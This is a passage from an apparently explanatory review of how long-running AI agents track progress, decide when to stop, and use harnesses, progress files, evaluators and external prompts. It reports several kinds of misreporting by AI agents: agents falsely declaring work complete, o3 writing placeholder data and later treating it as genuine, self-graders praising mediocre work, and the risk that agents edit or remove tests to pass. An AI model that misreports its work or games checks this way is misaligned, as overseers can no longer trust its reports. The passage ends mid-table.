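A follow-up with small programming repairs supports the same conclusion. A quarter of its tasks asked for only one repair, so losing count can't explain failure on those, yet the standard and gated agents still completed nothing. The coding tool Aider completed 92% of these tasks, with or without the tracking controller. Some work units were also harder than intended, since no system completed any of the backlogs made up entirely of consistency checks.

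### How much of the work the controller did

The tracking controller finished jobs that the agents could not finish alone, but it did some of the work itself. Cai and colleagues tested its components with gpt-4.1 in LangGraph. The gate had reached 39% success, and removing duplicates did not improve on that. Remembering search pages raised success to 44%, and doing both also gave 44%. Success reached 72% only when they added a buffer for submitting documents from earlier search results.

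The buffer therefore accounts for 28 of the 42 points gained over the standard controller, or about two thirds, though adding the parts in another order might have given a different split. This would also explain why gpt-4.1-mini, which managed almost nothing alone, did as well as gpt-4.1 with the tracking controller. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the results include the controller's help. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants 100 items which part of the system stores them, but the result is weaker evidence about models, because a harness that counts and submits the items leaves the model with much less to persist at.

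Commercial coding agents come with their own harnesses, so Cai and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with gpt-5.4 on the 18 collection tasks with the largest targets. They ran each agent with a default prompt, which told it to continue until the verifier showed the target, and with a longer prompt containing a checklist of things to track. The checklist made no difference to success, as both agents completed seven of the nine tasks with 50 items and three of the nine with 100 with either prompt.

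Some decline is unavoidable. If every 50 items carried the same risk of failure, success on seven ninths of the shorter tasks would imply

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.60$$

for the longer ones, or between five and six tasks out of nine. Three is worse than that, but with nine tasks per combination the difference could be chance. The identical totals also suggest that certain tasks were hard for every agent, perhaps because the last few valid items were difficult to find. The agents found many valid items on average even at 100, so most of the failed runs were probably partial successes. Both models have since been superseded.

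### Whether agents know how far along they are

An agent that decides for itself when to stop needs some idea of its own progress. Wang and colleagues tested this with an existing benchmark, $\tau^2$-bench, in which an agent solves telephone and internet problems for a simulated customer. They added a rule that the agent must end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task unfinished, or complete. A program replayed each conversation and worked out the true stage from the state of the simulated phone and account. Before the agent had acted, the program accepted either of the first two tags, because the phone's state is the same in both stages.

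Four of the eleven models that did the full set of tasks usually left the tag out. The table shows the percentage of correct tags for some of the models that usually included it.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 91 | 6 | 89 |
| gpt-5.5 | 99 | 12 | 87 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 96 | 42 | 68 |
| gpt-6-astra | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 99 | 74 | 64 |

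(For gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-astra, these figures ignore a wrapper that the models put around their replies. The strict scoring rejected the wrapper and gave gpt-6-astra zero throughout.)

The older models lost track in the middle of the work. Among the models that did worst there, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage from before the agent had acted, and the rest marked the work as complete too soon. If a harness relied on these tags, naming an earlier stage could make an agent repeat work, and marking the work complete too soon would end the run early.

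The newest models are mostly right when they report that a task is still unfinished, but they are slow to report that it is done. Claude Opus 5 also shows this pattern. It was correct 95% of the time partway through and 64% of the time after completion. The delay may be reasonable. In 42 opportunities on tasks that didn't end with a transfer to a human, gpt-6-astra never reported completion before the customer had said something like "it works now". The simulated phone was already fixed each time, but an agent that can't see the phone has good reason to wait for the customer. In a second test, where each conversation followed a script, Opus 5 was also almost always right about completion.

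In that second test, called StageIF, the experimenters wrote the conversation up to the point where the model had to report. Seven models delivered a correct report between 54% and 98% of the time when the task was complete, but only 0% to 35% when one step was done and another remained. Most failures were missing reports, or tool calls in place of a report. Telling the model the correct stage generally did not close the gap, so this test measures whether models deliver a required report more than whether they know which stage they have reached.

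The wrong tags didn't necessarily do any harm. They did not control the runs in $\tau^2$-bench, and gpt-5.5 completed one task after mislabelling both of its mid-run reports. To see what happens when reports do control the run, Wang and colleagues compared two harnesses in simulated jobs with eight models. One ended the run according to a stage marker in the model's reply, and the other ended it when a reply contained no tool call. The marker version completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of its runs, while missing markers ended 22.7%. The two versions also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the stopping rule, but a harness that stops whenever the model omits a marker will clearly lose many runs.

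### Wrapping up as the context window fills

Some agents stop early because they misjudge how much of their context window is left. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had used that kept track of its own context window. As the model approached its estimated limit, it summarised its progress, took shortcuts and sometimes left tasks incomplete, even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and it gave these wrong estimates very precisely. Cognition calls this behaviour "context anxiety".

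An instruction at the start of the prompt was not enough to prevent this, so the engineers repeated it at the end. They also switched on a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. This worked well, and the model behaved as if it had ample space. This is good evidence that the estimate caused the early endings, since the amount of text the model could actually use had not grown.

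The same pressure led Sonnet 4.5 to write more notes as its context window filled. In some cases, Cognition saw it spend more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

Anthropic, the model's developer, also warned in its prompting advice that Claude may try to wrap up work near the context limit. It recommended telling the model if the harness compacts its context or lets it save notes to files. When Anthropic built a harness for long jobs, compaction alone was not enough, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still hurry to finish. The engineers had to use *context resets*, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with a structured handover.

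Newer models seem to have this problem less, or not at all. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone when Claude Opus 4.5 ran in the same harness, and that the resets had become "dead weight". In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, calls Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. This is a customer story on Anthropic's own website, and it doesn't say how often the model still stops early. Neither company has published a rate for the older model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

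A workaround can also stay in place after the problem it was meant to solve has gone. For example, a harness that still resets the context every hour makes a newer agent work from a handover document when it could have kept its full history. Developers therefore need to retest workarounds with each new model.

### Carrying on when it isn't working

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent nearly two weeks misclicking in the AI Village's store contest. It ran for two hours each weekday, so this came to as much as 20 hours of running time. The agent blamed the software, and its own account, AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, describes "catastrophic system failures".

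In this case, the agent was right to persist with the goal, because it couldn't win a sales contest without a product. Its mistake was to persist with a false diagnosis. Trying again later or reporting the fault makes sense if the shop's software is broken, but an agent that is clicking in the wrong place should check where its clicks land or use the keyboard.

In December 2025 the same agent spent two and a half days (about ten hours, at four hours a day) trying to receive one file, a web page with a status board that another agent had made. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), a machine-written summary, lists the attempts. The file did not arrive by email, links to a shared drive failed, and one of the download programs the agent tried was not installed. On the first day another agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, sent the file through the group chat as 23 blocks of encoded text. On the third day Gemini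 3 Pro sent it again in 24 blocks, and this time it arrived intact.

The agent changed its methods and eventually succeeded, but the work was a poor use of half a week. The staff had told every agent to choose its own goal, so this one could have dropped the file at any time.

An agent can also keep running without doing any work. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, another machine-written summary, the agent responded to obstacles by posting hundreds of nearly identical messages about waiting. In one message, it correctly identified the loop but continued it: "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." A harness that checks only whether the agent is still posting messages would count this as activity.

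Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave up too early. The staff of the AI Village report that it often despaired, and that it once spent days convinced it was trapped before publishing a plea for help. An agent that believes the system is broken can either give up or carry on, depending on whether it expects someone to repair it. The staff had not seen the same despair in Gemini 3 Pro, which persisted through setbacks.

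Wang and colleagues came close to giving agents an impossible task. They took an unfinished task, removed the tool the agent needed for the next step, and stated that another system was now responsible for that step. The task itself was unchanged, but the share of cases in which models reported it as complete rose from 6% to 64%. Because both changes were made at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. An agent may reasonably consider its own part finished when another system takes over. But the available tags included one for unfinished work, and a harness that acted on the false report would have dropped the remaining step.

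Agents also have trouble noticing that they are not making progress. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Park and Choi in which an agent loop that judged its own results accepted stagnation as improvement. Such an agent has no reason to stop, because it judges each attempt to be better than the last.

### A rule for stopping

Suppose a task is worth $V$ if it succeeds, an hour of work costs $c$, and each hour brings a probability $p$ of success. The agent should continue as long as

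$$pV > c.$$

Suppose a task is worth 10, the chance of success is 5% an hour, and an hour of work must return more than 1 to be worthwhile. An hour then returns only 0.5 on average, so the agent should stop. Continuing would make sense only if the chance were above 10% an hour or the task were worth more than 20. The required return should account for the best other use of the hour, so an agent with a promising alternative should give up sooner.

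Hours already spent don't appear in the formula, and an agent shouldn't carry on merely because it has invested a lot. But past failures should change its estimate of $p$. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that a method can work, and a workable method succeeds in any given hour with probability 20%. After $n$ failed hours, the probability that the method works at all is

$$q_n = \frac{0.8 \times 0.8^n}{0.8 \times 0.8^n + 0.2},$$

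and the chance of success in the next hour is $0.2\,q_n$. With $V = 10$ and $c = 1$:

| Failed hours so far | Chance that the method works at all | Chance of success in the next hour | Expected gain from the next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 16% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 67% | 13% | 1.34 |
| 6 | 51% | 10% | 1.02 |
| 7 | 46% | 9% | 0.91 |

The agent should stop after the seventh failure, but if compaction has removed four of the seven attempts from its context window, it will count only three failures and continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro did record its failures in the store contest, but as software errors. If an agent expects someone to fix such an error overnight, a failed attempt gives it little reason to doubt its method.

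The hourly rule needs a small change for work that accumulates. An agent that has just started a four-hour article cannot finish it within the next hour, so under the rule it would give up at once. The agent should instead compare the value of the finished article with the cost of all the remaining hours. To do this, it needs to know how much of the work it has already done.

Suppose a list of 100 valid addresses is worth 10 and an incomplete list is worth nothing. The agent finds four new valid addresses an hour, and each hour costs 1. With 60 addresses verified, finding the other 40 would cost 10, which is all the list is worth, so finishing is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 60. The next table shows what happens when the agent miscounts.

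| Verified | Agent's count | What it should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | Continue for 2.5 hours and gain 7.5 | Stops and earns nothing |
| 40 | 90 | Stop, because the rest would cost 15 | Continues, expecting to finish in 2.5 hours |
| 90 | 40 | Continue for 2.5 hours and gain 7.5 | Gives up |
| 100 | 90 | Stop | Keeps looking for addresses it doesn't need |

Overestimating progress can therefore make an agent stop too early or carry on too long, and so can underestimating it. The case in the second row is especially wasteful if the agent keeps counting duplicates. A gate alone makes this agent's result worse, because the agent judges itself finished after 2.5 hours and, if the gate prevents the run from ending, spends another 12.5 hours completing a list worth 10.

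Showing the agent the verified count would correct all four decisions. It wouldn't have helped with the status board, because the number of files received stays at zero until the transfer works. For a task like that, the agent or its harness can set a limit in advance, such as the seven hours in the earlier example, and drop the task or ask for help when the limit is reached.

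## Can written plans and progress files keep an agent on its goal?

An agent can use a seven-hour limit or a verified count of 90 addresses only while the figure is in its context window, so developers have agents write such information to files that later sessions can read. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the companies that build agent harnesses.

### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

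Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a design that uses written plans and progress files. In the company's standard harness, even Claude Opus 4.5 could not build a good copy of Anthropic's chat website from a one-line request. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that many features worked, and declare the job done.

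The new harness gives the first session a special prompt. Before any features are built, this session writes:

- a feature list, which expands the request into items that an agent can test (more than 200 for the chat website), all marked as failing
- a progress file, in which each session will record what it did
- a script that starts the website
- a first commit in Git, which stores every version of the code

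One item on the list gives five steps for testing the "New Chat" button and has a field that records whether the feature passes.

Each later session starts with an empty context window and works through the same routine:

1. Check which folder it is working in.
2. Read the progress file and the recent commits.
3. Start the website and test its basic functions, repairing them if necessary.
4. Choose the most important feature that still fails.
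5. Build that one feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
6. Mark it as passing, commit the code and write a summary.

An agent that starts a session and finds 140 features marked as failing has a clear reason not to declare the job done. Working on one feature at a time makes the agent less likely to run out of context halfway through a feature, and Git lets it undo a bad change.

The list helps only if agents don't remove or rewrite its entries. The prompt allows them to change only the pass field, and Osmani quotes its warning that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". Anthropic also chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it than ordinary text. Both measures rely on the agent's cooperation, but a harness could enforce the rule by refusing edits to anything except the pass field.

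A more serious weakness is that the agent grades its own work. Without explicit instructions, Claude often checked the code but missed that a feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic says browser tools improved this "dramatically", though the agent still missed some faults because it could not see certain pop-up windows. If the agent wrongly passes 5% of 200 features, no later session will choose those ten broken features, because sessions choose only from features marked as failing.

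Anthropic gives no success rate for this harness, with or without the files, so the claim that it works rests on the company's own report. Anthropic also notes that the harness was designed for web applications and still needs testing on other kinds of work.

### What Anthropic removed as its models improved

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes Anthropic's next harness, which divides the work between a planner, a generator that builds the program and an evaluator that tests it. The table compares the 2025 harness with two versions of the new one.

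| | November 2025 | 2026, with Opus 4.5 | 2026, with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Detailed feature list | High-level specification | High-level specification |
| Context | New session for each feature | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
| Unit of work | One feature | One feature | The whole program |
| Testing | By the agent that built it | By an evaluator after each feature | By an evaluator after the build |

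The fresh sessions were removed first, because Opus 4.5 no longer hurried to finish as its context window filled. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) date this improvement one model later, to Opus 4.6. The disagreement suggests that these were informal observations.

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness radically, but could not match the earlier results or tell which parts mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Opus 4.6 no longer needed the work split into features, and it worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but Anthropic found it worth the cost only for work at the limit of what the model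 could do alone.

The plan became less detailed. Rajasekaran told the planner to avoid technical details because a mistake in the specification would spread to everything built from it. This had apparently been a problem in 2025. Wilson says the first session could list hundreds of features and so force later sessions to carry out its mistaken design decisions. A detailed plan makes an agent less likely to drift but also commits it to decisions made when it knew least about the project.

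Rajasekaran compared the first 2026 version of the harness with a single agent, using the same model and one-sentence request for a program that makes video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, but its game did not respond to the keys. The full harness took six hours and cost $200, and its game was playable, although the character could get stuck behind a wall.

This compares only one run of each, and the harness had 18 times as much time and 22 times as much money. The better result may come from the larger budget, the evaluator or the plan. A fairer test would also spend $200 on the single agent, for example by repeatedly asking it to test and improve its game.

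### Five ways to carry a goal forward

Anthropic's harnesses combine several devices that other developers also use, separately or together.

| Device | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated plan | The task list or the original request | A copy near the end of the context window | The copy is out of date or has drifted from the request |
| State in files | Results, decisions and failed attempts | Text that a later session can read | No session reads it, or it contains an error |
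| Compaction | The older part of the context window | A summary from which the same agent continues | The summary omits something the agent needs |
| Fresh start | Files written for the handover | A new agent with an empty context window | The files omit something the new agent needs |
| Separate evaluator | Finished work and a list of criteria | A verdict and a list of faults | It approves faulty work, or its criteria miss the fault |

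Restating a plan should help an agent stay on its goal if models follow recent text more closely than text from hundreds of steps ago. Two experiments described earlier give this idea some support. Repeating the user's constraint made the inbox agent less likely to delete emails, and negotiating agents did better when every turn showed the time left. Neither experiment tested a task list, and in the first, the repetition mostly replaced a constraint that the summary had lost.

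Who writes the copy also matters. According to Prabaker and Wilson, Anthropic's 2026 harness regularly gives the generator and evaluator the planner's original specification, which the planner does not keep rewriting. Many coding agents instead restate a to-do list that they edit themselves. If the newsletter agent's list on Wednesday reads "update the tracker, choose fonts, index the notes", repeating it will keep the agent's attention on the wrong tasks.

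Adding the plan at the end is also cheaper than changing the start of the prompt. *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models can reuse the stored beginning of an earlier prompt at 10% of the normal price, but only if it hasn't changed. The copies still accumulate, so a 500-token list added at each of 1,000 steps comes to 500,000 tokens, compared with 25,000 if the harness adds it every 20 steps.

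*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) gives an example of a useful progress file. Over a few days, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Its progress file recorded completed tasks, accuracy at various points, known limitations and failed approaches. One sample entry records a method that could not handle the equations, along with its replacement. Without such entries, the agent retries failed approaches in later sessions.

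The agent could also edit its plan, but it could check its work against CLASS, an established program outside its own files. The plan set a target of agreement with CLASS to within 0.1%. The finished program agreed to within 1% on its various outputs, but it was not acceptably accurate in every situation. Mishra-Sharma first gives the goal as 0.1% and later as "sub-percent accuracy", a much easier target. A reader can notice the change because the plan contains the original number.

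A few tests have compared agents with and without memory. Anthropic reports that a folder for notes raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information, from 60.4% to 67.2%. This result covers one model and comes from its developer. On PushBench, general-purpose memory helped gpt-5.4 far more than gpt-4.1-mini, which is independent evidence that the benefit depends on the model.

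Models also differ in what they write down. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Pokémon, it recorded what the game's characters said. After 14,000 steps it had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, but had got no further than the game's second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files and had won three of the game's badges. One of its files listed lessons from its own failures, such as which opponents to defeat quickly. Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model generally, so better notes may explain only a small part of its lead.

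Compaction preserves continuity, while a fresh start gives the agent an empty context window but uses more tokens and adds delay and complexity. A fresh start should also reduce self-imitation, because it removes the agent's past actions from the window, although Anthropic did not test this. Cursor's group of agents needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

Newer models make better use of compaction. On BrowseComp, a related search test, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction it was allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Anthropic's accounts include no measured comparison of compaction with fresh starts, and Wilson recommends testing both on the job in question.

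A harness can also keep the full history outside the context window. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, a permanent log stores every event, and the harness can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action, so compaction no longer destroys information. But something still has to prompt the agent to look. If a summary has dropped the ban on paid advertising, the newsletter agent has no reason to search the log for one.

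When asked to judge their own work, agents tended to praise it even when a person could see it was mediocre. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of itself. Before the generator built each feature, the two agents agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The agreement for one part of the game maker contained 27 criteria. After the build, the evaluator used the program as a player would and reported specific faults.

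In early runs, the evaluator tested superficially. It found real problems but then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and changed its prompt, repeating this several times before the results were reasonable. The final evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly.

An evaluator can also judge only what it can perceive. In the music program, which took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator found that the recording button didn't record anything. But Claude can't hear, and Prabaker and Wilson report that the people who listened to the music judged it poor.

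Automated tests have similar gaps. For a while, the agent in Mishra-Sharma's project tested its program with only one set of physical values, so it could not detect errors that appeared only with other values. Criteria taken from memory can also reintroduce an old error. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a writing service that scores drafts against editorial principles and a description of the user's style, both taken from memory. If the description is wrong, the service will score drafts against the wrong style.

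### When the notes preserve an error

A progress file's record of failed approaches is useful because an agent relies on it in later sessions, but this also means a false entry can do harm, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes on supposed interface errors, mentioned earlier. Each misclick could add an entry, so ten mistakes by the agent could look like ten separate observations of a bug. Gemini's complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers, according to AI Village's review of 2025.

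The same review describes a related habit of o3, which wrote plausible placeholders when it could not find real data and later treated them as genuine. An unlabelled placeholder looks the same as a fact to an agent that reads it in a new session.

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a similar problem in a run of the game Pokémon Blue. In that game, a guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink. In later remakes he wants tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistakenly treated the tea as necessary and spent many hours trying to get it. Google calls this "context poisoning", in which false information gets into the agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove.

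These cases involve models from 2025, and later models seem to do better. AI Village staff found that agents in late 2025 tended to be more truthful, but that finding doesn't show how often a current model writes a false note or how long it keeps relying on one. Osmani warns that agents can still learn a shortcut from a few unusual cases and apply it too widely.

A fresh start does not solve this problem, because the new agent reads the same files. It could make it worse, because the original agent may still have had the raw screenshots in its context window, while its successor has only the conclusion. Four agents in the AI Village once believed in sign-ups that never existed, because all their memory files repeated the same mistake.

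Notes are easier to correct if they keep observations separate from explanations. For example, "I clicked at this position and the page did not change" remains true whether the button is broken or the agent missed it, but a later session that reads "The button is broken" has no reason to check where it is clicking. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a dated log of what the agent tried, which bug the evaluator found, which repair followed and whether it worked.

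One of Opus 4.6's Pokémon notes records a wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along a range of coordinates, with the step at which the agent established this. Another session can use the coordinates to find the wall and test it. But the word "confirmed" may discourage it from trying, so it could fail to find a gap that the agent had missed.

Developers are also working on ways to repair notes. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026) includes "repairable memory" among the things long-running agents need. Anthropic offers a "dreaming" feature meant to organise an agent's memory and correct its mistakes. But such a process needs evidence from outside the notes to correct a false note reliably. If an agent misclicks and then records in every file that the button is broken, rereading the files won't reveal the misclick.

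### When a record is worth keeping

Suppose the newsletter agent writes: "The sign-up form fails because the host has an outage. Wait for the host to fix it." Writing this takes $w$ hours, and each of $k$ later sessions spends $r$ hours reading it. If the note is right, which has probability $q$, it saves each session $s$ hours of investigation. If it is wrong, each session loses $d$ hours by waiting for a repair that will never come. The expected gain in hours is

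$$k\,[\,qs - (1-q)d - r\,] - w.$$

Now suppose each session first submits a test address to the form, which takes $c$ hours and shows whether the note is right. The agent then avoids the loss from a false note, and the gain becomes

$$k\,[\,qs - r - c\,] - w.$$

Take $w = 0.1$, $r = 0.05$, $s = 0.5$, $d = 3$, $c = 0.1$ and four later sessions:

| Probability that the note is right | Gain if sessions trust it | Gain if sessions check it |
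|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 80% | −1.1 hours | 0.9 hours |

An unchecked note has to be right about 88% of the time to break even, because a false one wastes six times as much time as a true one saves. Checking is worthwhile whenever $c < (1-q)d$, which at 90% certainty means any check that takes less than 18 minutes. The second formula slightly understates the benefit, because a session that finds the note false can delete it, so later sessions don't have to read or check it.

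A record therefore has to meet three conditions. Someone or something must read it, because if $k = 0$ the agent has wasted the time it spent writing. It must be checked against the world unless it is very likely to be right or an error would do little harm. It must also change what the agent does next. If every session would have waited for the host anyway, $s$ is zero and writing even a true note wastes time.

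Anthropic's feature list meets these conditions fairly well. The agent reads it in every session, tests each feature in a browser before marking it as passing, and uses the marks to choose which feature to build next. The newsletter agent's subscriber tracker can meet them too, if the agent takes the figures from the dashboard and uses them on Thursday to choose between writing another post and emailing editors. If it would write the post regardless of the figures, it should skip the tracker.

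## Do prompts from outside keep agents productive?

A subscriber tracker can affect the newsletter agent's work only if the agent opens it. If the agent has stopped, or is busy choosing fonts, it may need an *external prompt* to return to the tracker. An external prompt is a message from outside the agent's loop that restarts or redirects the agent. It can come from a person, a timer, another agent or the harness.

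External prompts differ mainly in how much they add to what the agent already has.

| Prompt | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bare "continue" | "Keep going." | Another turn |
| Restated goal | "Win 100 subscribers by Sunday without paid advertising." | The original wording, near the end of the context window |
| Verified progress | "The dashboard shows 60 subscribers." | A fact that the agent may have wrong |
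| Correction by a person | "The form works. You are clicking next to the button." | The judgement of someone who can see the mistake |
| Timed wake-up | "It is 9:00. Check for replies from editors." | A chance to notice what changed while the agent was idle |
| Nudge from another agent | "You have posted that message 11 times." | An observer's view, though the observer may share the mistake |
| Same prompt to a fresh session | The original assignment, sent again | An empty context window |

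A bare "continue" prompt can help only if the agent stopped while it still had useful work that it was able to do. It would have been useless to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the store contest, because that agent never stopped trying and needed feedback that its clicks were missing their targets. More information doesn't always help either. In AOS-Bench, a file of advice led GLM-5.3 to claim more tasks, but its success on heavy workloads did not improve.

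### The same prompt, again and again

The Ralph loop described earlier takes its tasks from a list, but the original is even simpler. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for coding agents, dates his first description to May 2025 and quotes his summary: "Ralph is a bash loop." Bash is a common language for command-line scripts, and *Ralph Wiggum Loop*, a programmer's note, prints the whole script:

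```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The script sends the text of one file to a coding agent. When the agent ends its run, the script starts a new run with an empty context window and sends the same text again. The agent finds its earlier work, including its failed attempts, in the project's files and version history. Huntley wants to avoid compaction and decide exactly what goes into each window, according to Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, which introduces an interview with him.

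The agent therefore reads the user's own words in every session instead of a summary of them. The loop otherwise works like any fresh start, which limits how much the agent imitates its earlier output but still passes on any false notes from earlier sessions.

The one-line version has no stopping condition, so it keeps restarting an agent that has already finished. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* describes a safer form that uses tests and other automatic checks to determine when to stop. This works for a program with good tests. The newsletter agent could use the subscriber count in the same way, but a goal such as "write a good guest article" has no obvious check.

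Feedbagel's *The Ralph Wiggum Technique* contrasts Huntley's loop with a version that Anthropic made later. Anthropic's version uses a *Stop hook*, a check that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to finish. The hook keeps the current session going, so the agent retains its history and still faces the risks of compaction and self-imitation that Huntley's loop avoids.

### Goals, timers and heartbeats in 2026

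In 2026, coding products turned these scripts into ordinary commands. Before that, a user with a long job might type "keep going" every few minutes for an hour, according to Daily Dose of DS's *Claude Code's /goal Command*. Anthropic's Claude Code added its /goal command in May 2026, according to claude-core's *The /goal Command*. The community guide *Goal Implementation* (Rais, 2026) reports that Codex and Hermes Agent support the same command.

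The user types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as "all tests pass". In Claude Code, a *turn* is everything the agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping. Anthropic's documentation explains what happens at the end of each turn:

1. The harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model.
2. That model answers that the condition is met, not yet met or impossible, and gives a short reason.
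3. If the condition is not yet met, the agent starts another turn with the reason as guidance. Otherwise the goal ends.

This is more useful than a bare "continue", since the agent learns what is missing. The "impossible" verdict also lets the agent stop when the task can't be done. However, the evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what the agent has shown in the conversation. It can read the subscriber count if the newsletter agent prints the dashboard, but if the agent merely writes that it has reached 100 subscribers, the evaluator may accept the claim. A Stop hook that runs a script can check the dashboard directly.

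Claude Code also stops the loop if the agent replies for several turns without using a tool. This would stop an agent that only posts messages about waiting, but not one that adds rows to a spreadsheet, because each row involves a tool call.

If background work holds up a goal for 30 minutes, the harness prompts the agent to check on it. The next check-in comes an hour later, and further ones follow every two hours. This makes six check-ins in ten hours, compared with 20 at a fixed half-hour interval. In an idle interactive session, the harness stops after three check-ins and waits for the user. A later update added this cap.

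Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes loops that run on a timer. The `/loop` command repeats a prompt at a fixed interval on the user's computer, and `/schedule` does so in the cloud. In one example, the loop checks a proposed code change every five minutes, answers reviewers' comments and fixes failed tests. If it continues overnight, it runs 288 times a day. The guide advises users to match the interval to how often what they are monitoring changes.

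OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a similar timer called a *heartbeat*. According to *Heartbeat and Cron*, a set of notes on its design, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default. The harness then calls the model with the contents of a short file and a history of past heartbeats. The agent can also schedule its own check-ins, for example to review unfinished projects every hour. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a code word that the harness doesn't pass on to the user, but the check still uses a full turn.

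With a 30-minute interval, the newsletter agent would wake 48 times a day and notice an editor's reply after 15 minutes on average. With a two-hour interval, it would wake 12 times a day and notice after an hour on average. If the editor needs an answer by tomorrow, the 36 extra wake-ups have no benefit, and they could do harm if the agent treats each one as a reason to produce something.

### PaperBench and the agent that could not stop

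The closest thing to an experiment on prompts of this kind comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), an OpenAI study in which agents tried to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each agent had 12 hours, internet access and a graphics processor. The researchers and the papers' original authors had broken the papers down into 8,316 requirements. A language model judged which requirements each attempt met, and the score is the weighted share met.

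The *basic agent* worked until the model ended the run or time ran out. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming it had finished or had met a problem it could not solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built an *iterative agent*, which could not end its run and received prompts to work through the job piece by piece. They tested three models with both agents, with three runs per paper in the main experiment.

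| Model | Basic agent (%) | Iterative agent (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | +5.9 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | −4.9 |

The two OpenAI models gained a lot, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost a quarter of its score. This makes sense if the main benefit was to prevent early stopping, since Claude rarely stopped early and so had little to gain. The new prompts may have disrupted a way of working that suited it better. Starace and colleagues suspect the prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had blocked early endings without changing the prompts. They did not test this, so the experiment can't separate the effect of blocking early endings from the effect of the new prompts.

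Extending the run from 12 hours to 36 added much less, raising o1's score from 24.4% to 26.0%. On a subset of four papers, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, even though the agent couldn't stop and kept working. People with doctoral training in machine learning overtook it after about a day. A 12-hour run by o1 cost about $400 per paper. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) later used both kinds of agent on a version of the benchmark that grades only the code, and capped each run at one hour for this reason.

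These models are now several generations old, so their scores and ranking are weak evidence about current agents. PushBench offers a more recent comparison that changes only the stopping rule. Its gate also helped gpt-5.4 on collection tasks, though much more in one harness than in the other.

### Do reminders reduce drift?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of goal reminders alone. They had small and medium-sized open-weight models play customers with goals such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. In some conversations, they reminded the model of its goal at the fourth and seventh turns.

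To measure drift, they compared the model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation in front of it. If $q_t(y)$ is the probability that the tested model gives to a piece of text $y$ at turn $t$, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives it, the divergence is

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two models agree completely. A second language model also rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the customer's goal, character and situation.

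| Model | Divergence, no reminder | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminder | Rating, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
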